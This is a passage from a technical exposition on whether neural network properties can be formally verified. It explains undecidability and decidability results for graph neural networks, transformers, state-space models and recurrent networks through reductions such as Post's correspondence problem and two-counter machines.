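Sälzer and Lange then replace the neighbourhood of the designated node with a tree. The tree has one node for every path that starts at the designated node, takes at most k steps and never immediately reverses along an edge. Each tree node has the same label as the graph node where its path ends. This construction, called unravelling, turns cycles into separate branches. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar construction and compares it to modal logic,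 where the truth of a formula at a node also depends only on such a tree.

For example, suppose the nodes a, b and c of a triangle have the labels 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and in each of two layers every node replaces its number with ReLU(own number + sum of neighbours). All three nodes hold 0.6 after the first layer and 1.8 after the second. Unravelling the triangle from a gives a row of five nodes, c, b, a, c, b, with the middle node a as the root. After the first layer, the three inner nodes hold 0.6 and the two end nodes hold 0.5. After the second, a holds 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, the same as in the triangle.

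The end nodes have the wrong number after the first layer, because each lacks a neighbour that its original has in the triangle. But this error would take two more layers to reach the root, and only one is left. Sälzer and Lange prove by induction that, in general, after j layers every tree node at most k − j steps from the root has the same vector as its original. For j = k, this covers only the root, which is the only node that matters.

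The degree limit makes the number of trees finite. If the degree is at most d, the root has at most d children and every other node has at most d − 1, since its parent is also a neighbour. The trees need a depth of k, or more if the input specification restricts labels further out. With degree at most 2 and depth at most 2, every tree is a row of nodes with at most two on either side of the root. Only the lengths of the two sides matter, not their order, so there are six shapes.

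The next table lists all six shapes for the classifier from the triangle example, with labels between 0 and 1. The root's label is r, the labels on one side are a1 and a2, numbered outwards from the root, and those on the other side are b1 and b2. All the sums are at least 0, so every unit is active and each shape needs only one linear program.

| Nodes on the two sides | Output at the root | Largest output |
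|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | r | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2r + 2a1 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 2r + 2a1 + a2 | 5 |
| 1 and 1 | 3r + 2a1 + 2b1 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 3r + 2a1 + a2 + 2b1 | 8 |
| 2 and 2 | 3r + 2a1 + a2 + 2b1 + b2 | 9 |

These six small calculations prove that the classifier's output is at most 9 for every node of every graph with degree at most 2 and labels between 0 and 1, however large the graph.

In general, the algorithm turns each tree into a ReLU network by copying every layer's network once for each tree node and giving each copy the right sums as input. Numbers sometimes have to pass through a layer unchanged, which takes two units, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). (The paper's formula puts another ReLU around the right-hand side, which would turn negative numbers into 0, but we can leave it out.) The algorithm then uses the method for linear programs to decide reachability for that network. It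 returns "yes" if some tree has suitable labels and "no" otherwise.

The number of trees grows quickly with depth. With degree 4, there are 70 trees of depth at most two, 82,251 of depth at most three and about 211 trillion of depth at most four. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) proves that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard even with degree 3, so no algorithm can solve it efficiently in the worst case.

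Sälzer and Lange conclude that robustness is also verifiable when the requirement is that one class always score strictly higher than all the others. This is correct, because the algorithm can check for a tie between each pair of classes separately. However, they call it obvious that the complement of this requirement is a list of linear inequalities, which is true for two classes but not for three. The outputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both have a tie for the top score, but their midpoint, (0.5, 1, 0.5), does not, and a set defined by linear inequalities always contains the midpoint of any two of its points.

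### What the tree argument depends on

The argument has to work in both directions. If a graph is a witness, so is its tree, which makes the algorithm complete. If a tree is a witness, some valid graph must be one too, which makes the algorithm sound. The second direction holds because the tree is itself a graph with a permitted degree and permitted labels, so it is a valid input whether or not it comes from a triangle. It therefore doesn't matter that the algorithm may give different labels to the two copies of b in the triangle's tree, which is impossible in the triangle itself.

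This works only if the trees satisfy the input specification. If a graph satisfies limits on degree and on nearby labels, so does its tree, but no tree can satisfy a requirement that the designated node lie on a triangle, since trees contain no triangles. Sälzer and Lange also assume that an algorithm can check whether a given graph meets the specification.

In the most common robustness question about graph networks, the valid inputs are all the graphs reachable from one given graph by a limited number of changes. The trees would then usually be invalid, but we don't need them, because there are only finitely many structures and we can unfold the network on each one directly. According to *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), earlier researchers verified job schedulers built on graph networks by unfolding them in this way and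 applying ordinary verifiers. Limiting the length of a transformer's input helps similarly, because there are only finitely many token strings up to a given length.

The output must also come from a single node, because unravelling doesn't preserve the output of graph classifiers. For example, a classifier that counts the nodes of its input returns 3 for the triangle and 5 for its tree. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification* summarises Sälzer and Lange's theorems as showing that verification is undecidable for graphs with unbounded connectivity and decidable when each node has a bounded number of neighbours. This summary doesn't distinguish node classifiers from graph classifiers. Sälzer and Lange note that their impossibility proof for graph classifiers still works if no node has more than four neighbours, so limiting the number of neighbours doesn't make graph classifiers verifiable.

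For node classifiers, the degree limit is essential. Without it, the root can have any number of children, so there are infinitely many trees even for a single layer. In 2023, Sälzer and Lange left open whether another argument could work without the limit. In 2026, Sälzer reported that the problem is undecidable for node classifiers with ReLU units and no degree limit, even if the labels come from a finite set.

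Sälzer and Lange already gave an example of how verifiability can fail. In it, a specification may require the graph to contain a "master" node that is joined to all the others. The master's sum over its neighbours' vectors then covers the whole graph, so a node classifier that reads its output at the master can do what a graph classifier does, and the impossibility proof for graph classifiers can be adapted. The tree argument fails because the tree no longer meets the specification. If a graph has a master node and any other edges, unravelling it to a depth of two gives a tree whose root is joined to its children but not to its grandchildren.

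A master node makes the set of properties unverifiable only if the degree is unlimited. If the specification also limits the degree to d, a graph with a master node has at most d + 1 nodes, so there are finitely many structures and the set is verifiable.

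## How to show that no algorithm can verify a set of properties

To show that a set of properties is not formally verifiable, we have to rule out every possible algorithm. We usually do this by reduction from a problem already proved undecidable. The reduction has to turn every instance of that problem into a network with input and output specifications, such that the property holds exactly when the answer to the instance is "yes".

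The translation must be correct in both directions. Every solution of the original problem must give a valid input with a valid output, which is usually easy to arrange. Every valid input with a valid output must also come from a solution. Most of the work goes into this second condition, because the network accepts any graph, including graphs that closely resemble a solution without being one.

Sälzer and Lange prove their impossibility theorem for graph classifiers through a chain of problems, each of which reduces to the next:

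1. Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about strings of letters.
2. Graph linear programming, which asks whether some labelled graph satisfies a given list of linear conditions.
3. Discrete graph linear programming, a restricted version in which most labels must be whole numbers from a fixed list.
4. The graph-classifier problem, which asks whether some graph makes a given classifier output 0.
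5. Reachability properties of graph classifiers.

### Post's correspondence problem

Emil Post introduced the puzzle in 1946. An instance is a finite list of tiles, each with one word on top and one at the bottom. The question is whether we can lay tiles in a row, using at least one tile and repeating tiles as often as we like, so that the top and bottom words spell the same string. Sälzer and Lange use this instance as their example:

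| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution. The top reads aab, ba, aab, b and the bottom reads aa, bb, aa, abb, and both spell aabbaaabb. No shorter sequence works. A solution must begin with tile 1, because the top and bottom words of each other tile differ within their first two letters. Only tile 3 can come next, and neither 1, 3, 1 nor 1, 3, 2 is a solution.

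An algorithm that tries all sequences of tiles in order of length finds a solution if there is one, but runs forever if there is none. No algorithm can decide every instance, because tiles can simulate programs. For any program, we can design tiles that force both rows to spell out a log of its run, with the bottom row one step ahead. The top row can catch up only if the program stops, so an algorithm that decided every instance would solve the halting problem.

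Many individual instances are still easy. The tiles (a, b) and (b, a), for example, have no solution, because the two rows always differ in their first letter.

### Writing a solution as a graph

A graph linear program consists of node conditions and graph conditions. A node condition combines linear inequalities with "and" and "or", and every node must satisfy it. The inequalities may use the numbers in the node's own label and the sums of its neighbours' labels. A graph condition is a list of linear inequalities on the sums of all labels in the graph.

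Sälzer and Lange write a solution as a graph with three chains of nodes. The top chain has one node per letter of the top row, followed by an end node without a letter, and the bottom chain does the same for the bottom row. Edges connect the nodes at equal positions, so the two chains form a ladder. The third chain has one node for every tile in the row. Each tile node has an edge to the place where its top word begins and an edge to the place where its bottom word begins. For the solution 1, 3, 1, 2, these places are:

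| Tile node | Tile | Top word begins at | Bottom word begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The graph has 10 + 10 + 4 = 24 nodes, each with at most four neighbours. For this instance, each label is a list of 189 numbers. Most are 0 or 1 and mark properties such as "belongs to the top chain" or "carries the letter a", and a few are positions. The linear conditions must exclude every graph that does not encode a solution.

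**Chains.** Every node stores its position in its chain. The first node has position 1 and its neighbour has position 2. For every node in the middle, twice its position must equal the sum of its two neighbours' positions, which forces the numbers to continue 3, 4, 5, etc. These rules still allow a separate ring of nodes that all have position 7, since 2 × 7 = 7 + 7. A graph condition excludes such rings by requiring the number of nodes in a chain to equal the position of its end node.

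A node receives only the sum of its neighbours' labels, which doesn't show which neighbour comes next in the chain. The nodes of each chain therefore carry the repeating marks L, M, R, and nodes with different marks store their data in different places in the label. For an L node, the M places in the sum then hold the next node's data, and the R places hold the previous node's data.

**Words.** Each node in the ladder also stores the letters and tile marks of the next few nodes, as far ahead as the length of the longest word on any tile. A condition enforces this by requiring a node's entry for distance j + 1 to equal the next node's entry for distance j. A condition on a single node can then check a whole word. If a node in the top chain is marked "tile 1 begins here", the letters at distances 0, 1 and 2 must be a, a and b. No other tile may begin at distance 1 or 2, and at distance 3 either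 a new tile must begin or the chain must end. In the example, the node at position 6 meets this condition because positions 6 to 8 spell aab and tile 2 begins at position 9.

Nodes on opposite sides of the ladder must carry the same letter, so both rows spell the same string. Each tile node has edges to two places, which must carry the same tile number. Another condition prevents these edges from crossing by comparing the positions stored in successive tile nodes. Without that condition, the tiles (a, b) and (b, a) would appear to have a solution, since the top words in the order 1, 2 and the bottom words in the order 2, 1 both spell ab.

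The conditions for a list of tiles are thus satisfiable exactly if the puzzle has a solution, so graph linear programming is undecidable.

### Checking the conditions with ReLU units

Sälzer and Lange build the classifier from small networks that they call gadgets. Each gadget measures by how much the graph violates one condition, and outputs 0 exactly when the condition holds. The basic gadget checks whether x is at most m:

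⟨x ≤ m⟩ = ReLU(ReLU(x − m) − ReLU(x − (m + 1)))

For m = 3, it gives:

| x | ReLU(x − 3) | ReLU(x − 4) | ⟨x ≤ 3⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The error grows with the violation until it reaches 1 and then stays there. To check that two conditions both hold, we add their errors, which cannot cancel because they are never negative. For example, to check whether x equals m, we add ⟨x ≤ m⟩ and ⟨−x ≤ −m⟩.

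An "or" is harder. Sälzer and Lange use ReLU(g − k·ReLU(1 − f)), where f and g are the errors of the two conditions and g is at most k. If f is 0, this gives ReLU(g − k) = 0, as it should, and if f is at least 1, it gives g. But if f is between 0 and 1, the result can be 0 even though neither condition holds, as when k = 1 and f = g = 0.5.

This is why the chain includes the discrete version of graph linear programming. In that version, one side of every "or" involves only labels from a fixed list of whole numbers, so that side's error is either 0 or at least 1. The conditions for the tile puzzle already have this form, because each "or" begins with a condition on marks, as in "no tile begins here, or the following letters are a, a, b". Another gadget checks that the labels are on the list. For the list {0, 1}, it adds a range check to ReLU(1/2 − |x − 1/2|), which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive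 between them.

The discrete version is unnecessary. The expression f − ReLU(f − g) is the smaller of f and g, so it is 0 exactly when at least one of the two conditions holds, whatever the labels are. For example, it is 0.5 when f = g = 0.5. Sälzer used the minimum this way in 2026 to check arbitrary combinations of linear inequalities.

The finished classifier needs only one message-passing layer, because the node conditions depend only on a node's own label and the sum of its neighbours' labels. The layer computes each node's error and passes on the labels. The readout computes the errors of the graph conditions from the sums of the labels and adds them to the errors of all nodes. The output is 0 exactly when the graph encodes a solution of the puzzle.

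The paper's formulas contain misprints. The equality gadget, for example, has m where it should have −m, so it would accept x = 2 for m = 3. One of the chain conditions requires the end node's position to be smaller than its neighbour's, so no graph could satisfy the program as printed. This section uses corrected versions; the fixes are simple and don't affect the theorem.

### The theorem and its corollary

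Given any list of tiles, an algorithm can write down the classifier, the input specification that accepts every graph, and the output specification y = 0. This reachability property holds exactly if the puzzle has a solution. The set of reachability properties of graph classifiers is therefore not formally verifiable if the input specifications admit graphs of unlimited size with enough edges and expressive enough labels, and the output specifications can require one output to equal a given number (Theorem 1).

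Corollary 1 extends the result to robustness. Sälzer and Lange add a second output that is always 0 and treat the two outputs as scores for two classes. The scores tie if the first output is also 0, and otherwise the first class scores higher. The robustness property "one class always scores strictly higher" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so the set of these robustness properties is not formally verifiable either.

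### Which ingredients the proof needs

The proof uses graphs of unlimited size, nodes with several neighbours, and labels that can store arbitrarily large numbers. The table shows how limiting some of these in the input specifications affects reachability for ReLU graph classifiers.

| Size of the graph | Degree | Labels | Formally verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| limited | any | any numbers | yes |
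| unlimited | at most 1 | any numbers | yes |
| unlimited | at most 2, or any higher limit | any numbers | no |
| unlimited | unlimited | from a finite set | no |
| unlimited | limited | from a finite set | yes |

If the size is limited, the search through graph structures is finite, so it always ends with an answer.

Sälzer and Lange's construction needs four neighbours per node, but two are enough. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that programs with only two counters can compute anything that other programs can, even if their only operations are adding 1 to a counter, subtracting 1 from it, and checking whether it is 0. No algorithm can therefore decide which of these programs stop.

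We can write a finished run of such a program as a chain with one node per step. Each node's label holds the current line of the program and the values of both counters. The node conditions require each node's successor to hold the result of the next step. Every instruction can be written as a linear condition, such as "the next node's counter equals this node's counter plus 1". The start node must hold the initial state and have no predecessor, every other node must have exactly one predecessor, and only a node where the program stops may lack a successor. If the graph condition requires at least one start node, a suitable graph exists if and only if the program stops, since a program that runs forever would need an infinite chain.

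Restricting the range of the labels doesn't make the set verifiable as long as their precision is unlimited. We can store the counter value n as the label 1/2^n, so that adding 1 halves the label, subtracting 1 doubles it, and the counter is 0 when the label is 1. Every label that stores a counter then lies between 0 and 1.

If the maximum degree is 1, an algorithm can decide the problem. The graph then consists of any number of separate single nodes and separate pairs. Once we fix which units are active for a pair, linear inequalities define the set of its possible labels. If the labels of n pairs all lie in this set, so does their average, and the n pairs together contribute n times as much to the readout as one pair with the average labels. An algorithm therefore only needs to find a whole number n and the sum of the labels for each kind of pair and activation pattern. If the average must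 be at most b, the sum must be at most n·b, which is a linear condition on both unknowns. The result is a set of linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, and algorithms can decide these. The same argument works for any number of separate pieces of limited size, say at most ten nodes each, so the impossibility depends on connected pieces of unlimited size.

If the labels come from a finite set, a reduction can represent large numbers through the graph's structure instead. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2025) presents a reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether given equations have a solution in whole numbers. Each number is the size of a group of nodes. The reduction expresses c = a × b by requiring every node in group A to have as many neighbours in group C as there are nodes in group B, and every node in group C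 to have exactly one neighbour in group A. For 6 = 2 × 3, each of the two A nodes has three C neighbours of its own.

This reduction needs only finitely many marks, but the degree must be unlimited, because the number of neighbours grows with the numbers in the equations. It also compares a sum over neighbours with a sum over the whole graph, so the network's layers must be able to compute both. Sälzer and Lange's classifiers sum over the whole graph only once, at the end.

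This does not matter for ReLU units. In *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024) proved the undecidability result that Sälzer reported for node classifiers with a finite set of labels. It holds even if the layers sum only over neighbours. The result carries over to graph classifiers. Since the labels come from a finite set, all values in the network are multiples of some fixed fraction 1/D. Each node can therefore contribute 0 to the readout if the node classifier rejects it and at least 1/D if it is accepted, so the total is positive exactly if the classifier accepts some node.

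The choice of activation function matters here. A truncated ReLU unit computes min(1, max(0, z)), so it cannot pass on large counts. *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* (Benedikt, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that satisfiability, meaning whether a network accepts some input, is decidable for networks of such units if the labels come from a finite set and no layer combines sums over neighbours with sums over the whole graph. This covers the common design in which all layers are local except a final readout. If one layer may combine the two kinds of sum, the problem is undecidable. The worst-case time complexity of the decidable case is still an open question.

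The proof uses a decidable logic that can count a node's neighbours and compare the sizes of groups of nodes in the whole graph. The same logic shows that verification is decidable for ReLU classifiers on graphs with a finite set of labels and limited degree. On these graphs, a node's final vector can take only finitely many values, and the output depends only on how many nodes have each value. The logic can express the question of whether some graph has suitable counts.

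Sälzer and Lange left it to future work to find the exact boundary between verifiable and unverifiable specifications. The later results settle particular classes, such as those in the table, but they don't provide a general test that applies to any input specification.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem still allows proofs about particular networks. For example, the two rows formed from the tiles (a, b) and (b, a) always differ in their first letter, so no graph encodes a solution and the classifier for these tiles never outputs 0.

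We can turn this proof into a sound method for all the tile classifiers. The method returns "never 0" if no tile could begin a solution or if every tile's top word is longer than its bottom word. Otherwise, it returns "unknown". It returns "unknown" on Sälzer and Lange's three tiles because tile 1 could begin a solution and tile 2's bottom word is longer than its top word. Adding more rules would settle more cases, but never all of them.

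Sound methods also exist for classifiers unrelated to tiles. Interval arithmetic, for example, needs no limit on the size of the graph. If all labels are at least 0, then so is the sum over any number of neighbours, and we can propagate this range through the layers as usual. If this shows that every node contributes at least 0.1 to the readout, then the total is at least 0.1 for every graph, which proves any property that only requires the total not to be 0. If the lower bound is negative, the method is inconclusive.

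Exact verification also remains possible for graphs of limited size. The earlier work on the robustness of graph classifiers that Sälzer and Lange reviewed considered only such graphs, so their theorem doesn't apply to it. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) studies networks that compute with fixed-width numbers. Their satisfiability problem is in NP if the number of nodes is limited and NEXPTIME-hard otherwise. But in tests that translated the problem directly into logical formulas, even going from one node to two dramatically increased verification time.

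A verdict for graphs of limited size also gives no guarantee for larger ones. The shortest solution of the three-tile puzzle gives a graph with 24 nodes, and no smaller graph makes the puzzle's classifier output 0. An exact verifier for graphs with up to 23 nodes would correctly report that none of them gives the output 0, even though a graph with 24 nodes does. If it checked the graphs one by one, it would have to consider about 10^83 structures with 23 nodes alone.

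No algorithm can calculate a sufficient limit for every classifier, because such an algorithm would make the whole set verifiable. The limit therefore has to come from the application, for example from the size of the largest molecule or road network that the classifier will ever receive.

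## Which kinds of network can be verified

Graphs are one kind of input with no fixed size. Transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks read text of any length, and a controller may apply the same small network thousands of times in a row. Since 2023, researchers have settled many of the basic cases for these networks.

Most results in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) concern satisfiability, the reachability property that a network accepts at least one input. If satisfiability is undecidable for some kind of network, so is every verification problem that contains it as a special case. If it is decidable, the result also covers specifications that can be built into the network. The paper gives the example of a transformer that should only accept texts in which a certain key is always followed by a suitable value. This requirement fails exactly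 when the transformer accepts some text that breaks the rule.

Theorists classify the decidable cases by the time or memory needed to solve them. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the instance, with no limit on time. A problem is in NEXPTIME if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in exponential time, so the certificate may be exponentially long. Every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in NEXPTIME. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and nobody knows one for PSPACE-complete problems. The prefix "co" means that the "yes" and "no" answers are swapped, so if a reachability question is NEXPTIME-complete, the matching robustness question is coNEXPTIME-complete.

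### Graph networks with coloured nodes

Sälzer and Lange let a node's label contain arbitrary real numbers. In 2024, Benedikt and colleagues instead gave each node some colours from a finite list, so its initial vector contains only 0s and 1s. Their graphs are directed, and a layer can sum over a node's outgoing neighbours, its incoming neighbours, the whole graph, or any combination of these. The network accepts a node if its final value is at least 1/2.

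Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for networks whose units are truncated ReLUs, which compute min(1, max(0, z)), and whose layers sum only over neighbours. This is because a node's vector can take only finitely many values, however large the graph is. For example, a unit that multiplies the number of red neighbours by 1/4 can output only 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, since four or more red neighbours all give 1. If all weights are rational, the sums in the next layer are again multiples of some fixed fraction, and only finitely many of these lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm can therefore list the possible values layer by layer and translate the network into a decidable logic that counts neighbours.

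This argument fails if a weight is irrational. For example, a unit that multiplies the number of outgoing neighbours by √2 and subtracts the number of incoming neighbours can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1.

The PSPACE algorithm unravels the graph into a tree, as in Sälzer and Lange's proof for node classifiers. Node degree is unbounded here, but trees whose nodes have at most exponentially many children are enough. The algorithm guesses such a tree branch by branch, storing only one branch at a time.

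Satisfiability is undecidable if one layer may combine these sums with sums over the whole graph. The vectors still take only finitely many values, but the reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem works. Before truncating, a unit can subtract the number of nodes in one group across the whole graph from the number of a node's neighbours in another group. The truncated result still shows whether the difference is positive, so two such units can make the comparison the reduction needs.

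Ordinary ReLU units can pass large numbers on to other nodes, so sums over neighbours are enough to make the problem undecidable if the layers use both edge directions. To see how such a network can multiply, suppose that a node x has edges to 3 nodes marked A, 4 nodes marked B and some nodes marked D. The network can check that there are exactly 12 D nodes as follows:

1. Node x sends the number 4, its count of B nodes, to its neighbours.
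2. Each A node compares this number with the number of its own neighbours marked C, so each must have 4 of them.
3. Each A node sends its count of C nodes back to x, which adds up 4 + 4 + 4 and compares the total with its number of D nodes.

If the layers sum only over outgoing neighbours, an A node can still have an edge to some node marked X, but the network cannot check that this node is x itself, so the C counts may differ from 4. A node's value here depends only on its own colours and its outgoing neighbours' values, and we can choose these neighbours independently of each other. This lets Benedikt and colleagues describe the infinite set of possible values with formulas of linear arithmetic over the whole numbers. Satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete for these networks. It becomes undecidable if the ReLU layers may also sum over the whole graph, even with outgoing edges only.

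### Colours and real-valued labels

Benedikt and colleagues describe their results as incomparable with Sälzer and Lange's. An undecidability result for coloured graphs carries over to real-valued labels if the input specification can restrict the labels to 0 and 1, but a decidability result doesn't, because real-valued labels can store information that colours can't.

Truncated ReLU networks show the difference. On coloured graphs, satisfiability is decidable for them if no layer mixes the two kinds of sum, as Benedikt and colleagues proved in 2026. With labels between 0 and 1, it is undecidable. We can reuse the chain from the last section that records the run of a two-counter program and stores a counter value n as 1/2^n. A node with label x has to check that its successor's label y is half as large, and two truncated units can do this:

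min(1, max(0, x − 2y)) + min(1, max(0, 2y − x))

This sum is 0 exactly if x = 2y. A final layer adds up the errors of all nodes and subtracts the total from 1/2, so the result reaches the threshold of 1/2 only if no node has an error. No layer mixes the two kinds of sum. Whether a decidability result for graph networks applies therefore depends on which labels the result allows.

### Which open cases the 2026 result settles

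The 2024 paper left open whether satisfiability is decidable for truncated ReLU networks that use only outgoing edges but may mix both kinds of sum. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) gave a partial answer, proving that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete if all weights are whole numbers.

The 2026 paper makes it possible to show that the open case, rational weights, is decidable. Benedikt and colleagues remark that the version of their logic with only outgoing edges stays decidable even if its formulas mix neighbour counts with counts over the whole graph. The 2024 paper contains an algorithm that translates these networks into such formulas. The 2024 paper allows edges from a node to itself and the 2026 paper doesn't, but we can mark the nodes that have such an edge with an extra colour and adjust the counts.

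The same argument settles whether such a network accepts every node of some graph, because the logic can express that the number of rejected nodes is 0. For ReLU networks that sum only over outgoing neighbours, this question was also open in 2024. The new logic doesn't help there, because a node can take infinitely many values.

### Graph networks with fixed-width arithmetic

Real graph networks store numbers in a fixed number of bits. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout* assumes that sums saturate, meaning that any sum too large for the format is stored as the format's largest number. An 8-bit format that ends at 127, for example, stores both 200 and 300 as 127. Under this assumption, verification is decidable for graphs of any size and for any activation function. It is PSPACE-complete for networks that sum only over neighbours and (co)NEXPTIME-complete for networks that also sum over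 the whole graph.

Sums over the whole graph add little computation to running a network, but they make verification harder because every node's value can depend on every other node. The verification algorithm can no longer examine a tree one branch at a time, and has to work out how many nodes of each possible kind the graph contains.

The results cover questions such as whether every power plant the network classifies as essential has at least three substations. They also apply to networks that people might use, since storing the weights as 8-bit integers usually changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in the paper's experiments.

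### Transformers

A transformer turns each symbol of a text into a vector that depends on the symbol and its position. In each layer, an attention head computes a score for every pair of positions and converts the scores into weights. Each position then receives a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, and a small network combines this average with the position's own vector. Sälzer and colleagues study encoders that read a text and return a single number computed at the last position. They leave out transformers that also have a decoder, because these are so powerful that almost every question about them is easily shown to be undecidable.

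Satisfiability is undecidable for encoders too. The proof assumes that the attention heads use hardmax, which gives equal weight to all positions with the highest score and none to the others. It also assumes that ReLU networks compute the scores and combine the vectors, and that the vector at position i contains the numbers i and 0 + 1 + … + i.

The reduction starts from a puzzle whose tiles have colours instead of the words on Post's tiles. An instance consists of finitely many kinds of tile, with rules for which kinds may go side by side and which may go one above the other. The first row has one tile, and each later row has one more than the row before. The question is whether we can fill some number of rows by these rules, beginning with one given tile and ending with another. This is undecidable because each row can record a program's memory after one more step. A program can start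 using at most one new memory cell per step, so one extra tile per row is enough.

The text lists the tiles row by row, and the transformer has to check every pair of neighbouring tiles. Finding the next tile in a row is easy, but the tile above is further away. The sums 0 + 1 + … + i help here because they are the positions at which the rows begin. If we count positions, rows and columns from 0, the rows begin at positions 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The transformer can find the tile above position 8, for example, like this:

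1. A head gives equal weight to every position i for which 0 + 1 + … + i is at most 8. These are the positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 1.5, and doubling it gives the row, 3.
2. A head in the next layer gives all its weight to position 3 and reads off the sum stored there, 6. The column is therefore 8 − 6 = 2.
3. The tile above is in row 4 and column 2, which is position 10 + 2 = 12. A third head reads the tile at that position.

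A ReLU network then checks whether the two tiles may be placed one above the other. In the last layer, an attention head attends to the positions where a check has failed, if there are any. The transformer returns 1 only if every check succeeds.

These numbers need few bits. If a text has a million symbols, the largest sum is about 5 × 10^11, which takes 39 bits. Sälzer and colleagues prove that satisfiability remains undecidable even if the transformer's precision is limited to a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length.

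If the length of the text is limited, satisfiability is decidable for every transformer that a program can evaluate, because the program can try every text. But the number of texts is still huge. With 50,000 different symbols, there are about 10^4699 texts of length 1,000. The complexity depends on how we write the length limit n. In unary notation, n is a row of n strokes, so the problem statement is at least as long as any allowed text, and satisfiability is NP-complete. In binary notation, 1,000,000 has only 20 digits, so the texts can be exponentially longer than the problem statement, and satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete.

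Fixed-width arithmetic also makes the problem decidable, even when the input length is unlimited. If the positional encodings repeat periodically, as is common in practice, satisfiability is in NEXPTIME. If they can be arbitrary, it is decidable and NEXPTIME-hard. According to Sälzer and colleagues, fixed-width arithmetic affects the complexity in a similar way to a limit on the length.

All the methods for verifying transformers that Sälzer and colleagues reviewed are incomplete, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them.

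### State-space models and recurrent networks

State-space models, an alternative to transformers, read a text from left to right. Each layer has a state, a list of numbers that it updates after every symbol by multiplying the old state by a matrix and adding a vector that depends on the new symbol. In the models studied in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025), the layer then applies a ReLU network to the state and the symbol, and passes the result to the next layer.

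Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is undecidable for these models by reducing from the halting problem for programs with two counters. Each symbol of the text gives an instruction that the program carries out and the line that comes next. The text can leave out the values of the counters because the model can calculate them as running sums. Suppose the text begins with "add 1, add 1, subtract 1, check that the counter is 0". The running sums are 1, 2, 1 and 1, but the last instruction requires a 0, so the model rejects the text. Later layers check that every instruction fits the running sums and the program. The model accepts exactly the texts that describe a complete run that stops, so it accepts some text if and only if the program stops.

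After n steps, the counters are at most n, so they need only about log n bits. The problem therefore remains undecidable if the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

Two restrictions make it decidable again:

- **Limited length.** Satisfiability is NP-complete if the problem gives the limit in unary, and in NEXPTIME if it gives the limit in binary.
- **Fixed-width arithmetic.** If the number of bits is constant or given in unary, satisfiability is in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete for diagonal models, which update each number in the state separately and may choose the factors by the current symbol. If the problem gives the number of bits in binary, the best known algorithm may need exponential memory.

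Fixed-width arithmetic makes verification possible because the model can have only finitely many states. A state of two 8-bit numbers, for example, has at most 65,536 possible values. If the model is in the same state at two points in a text, we can delete the text between them without changing the final output. The shortest text that the model accepts therefore never repeats a state, so its length is limited by the number of states. An algorithm can guess this text symbol by symbol, storing only the current state and the number of symbols so far.

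The same argument applies to recurrent networks, which also carry a state from one symbol to the next but apply a ReLU layer to the old state and the new symbol together. Bollig proves that, with exact arithmetic, satisfiability is undecidable for them even if the text uses only finitely many symbols. His proof starts from probabilistic automata, which are machines with finitely many states that move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some text leads it to a final state with probability at least 1/2.

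In one of Bollig's examples, the machine has two states and starts in state 1, which is also the final state. From either state, the symbol α takes it to state 1 with probability 1/3 and to state 2 with probability 2/3. The symbol β swaps the two states. The probability of being in state 1 is 1/3 after α and 2/3 after αβ.

A recurrent network can compute these probabilities exactly by storing the probability of each state in its units. A layer's weights are fixed, but the probabilities depend on the symbol, so Bollig makes one copy of each state for every symbol. Each copy's unit has a bias of −1 and receives an extra +1 if the network has just read that copy's symbol. For all other copies, the sum is a probability minus 1, which is never positive, so ReLU sets it to 0. After the text α, the two copies for α hold 1/3 and 2/3, and the two copies for β hold 0.

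This example produces only four different probabilities, but in general their denominators can grow with every symbol. In fixed-width arithmetic, the network would have finitely many states, so satisfiability would be decidable. Limiting the length of the text also helps, because we can unroll the network into an ordinary ReLU network with one copy of the layer per symbol.

### Networks that run on their own output

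In *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026), a ReLU network with at most four units per hidden layer takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs four new numbers in the same range, which become its next input. The reachability problem is whether some starting point in a given box eventually leads into another given box. Similar questions arise when a neural network controls a machine in a loop.

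Bournez and colleagues show that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has finitely many internal states and an unlimited tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, it reads one cell, may change it, and moves to a neighbouring cell.

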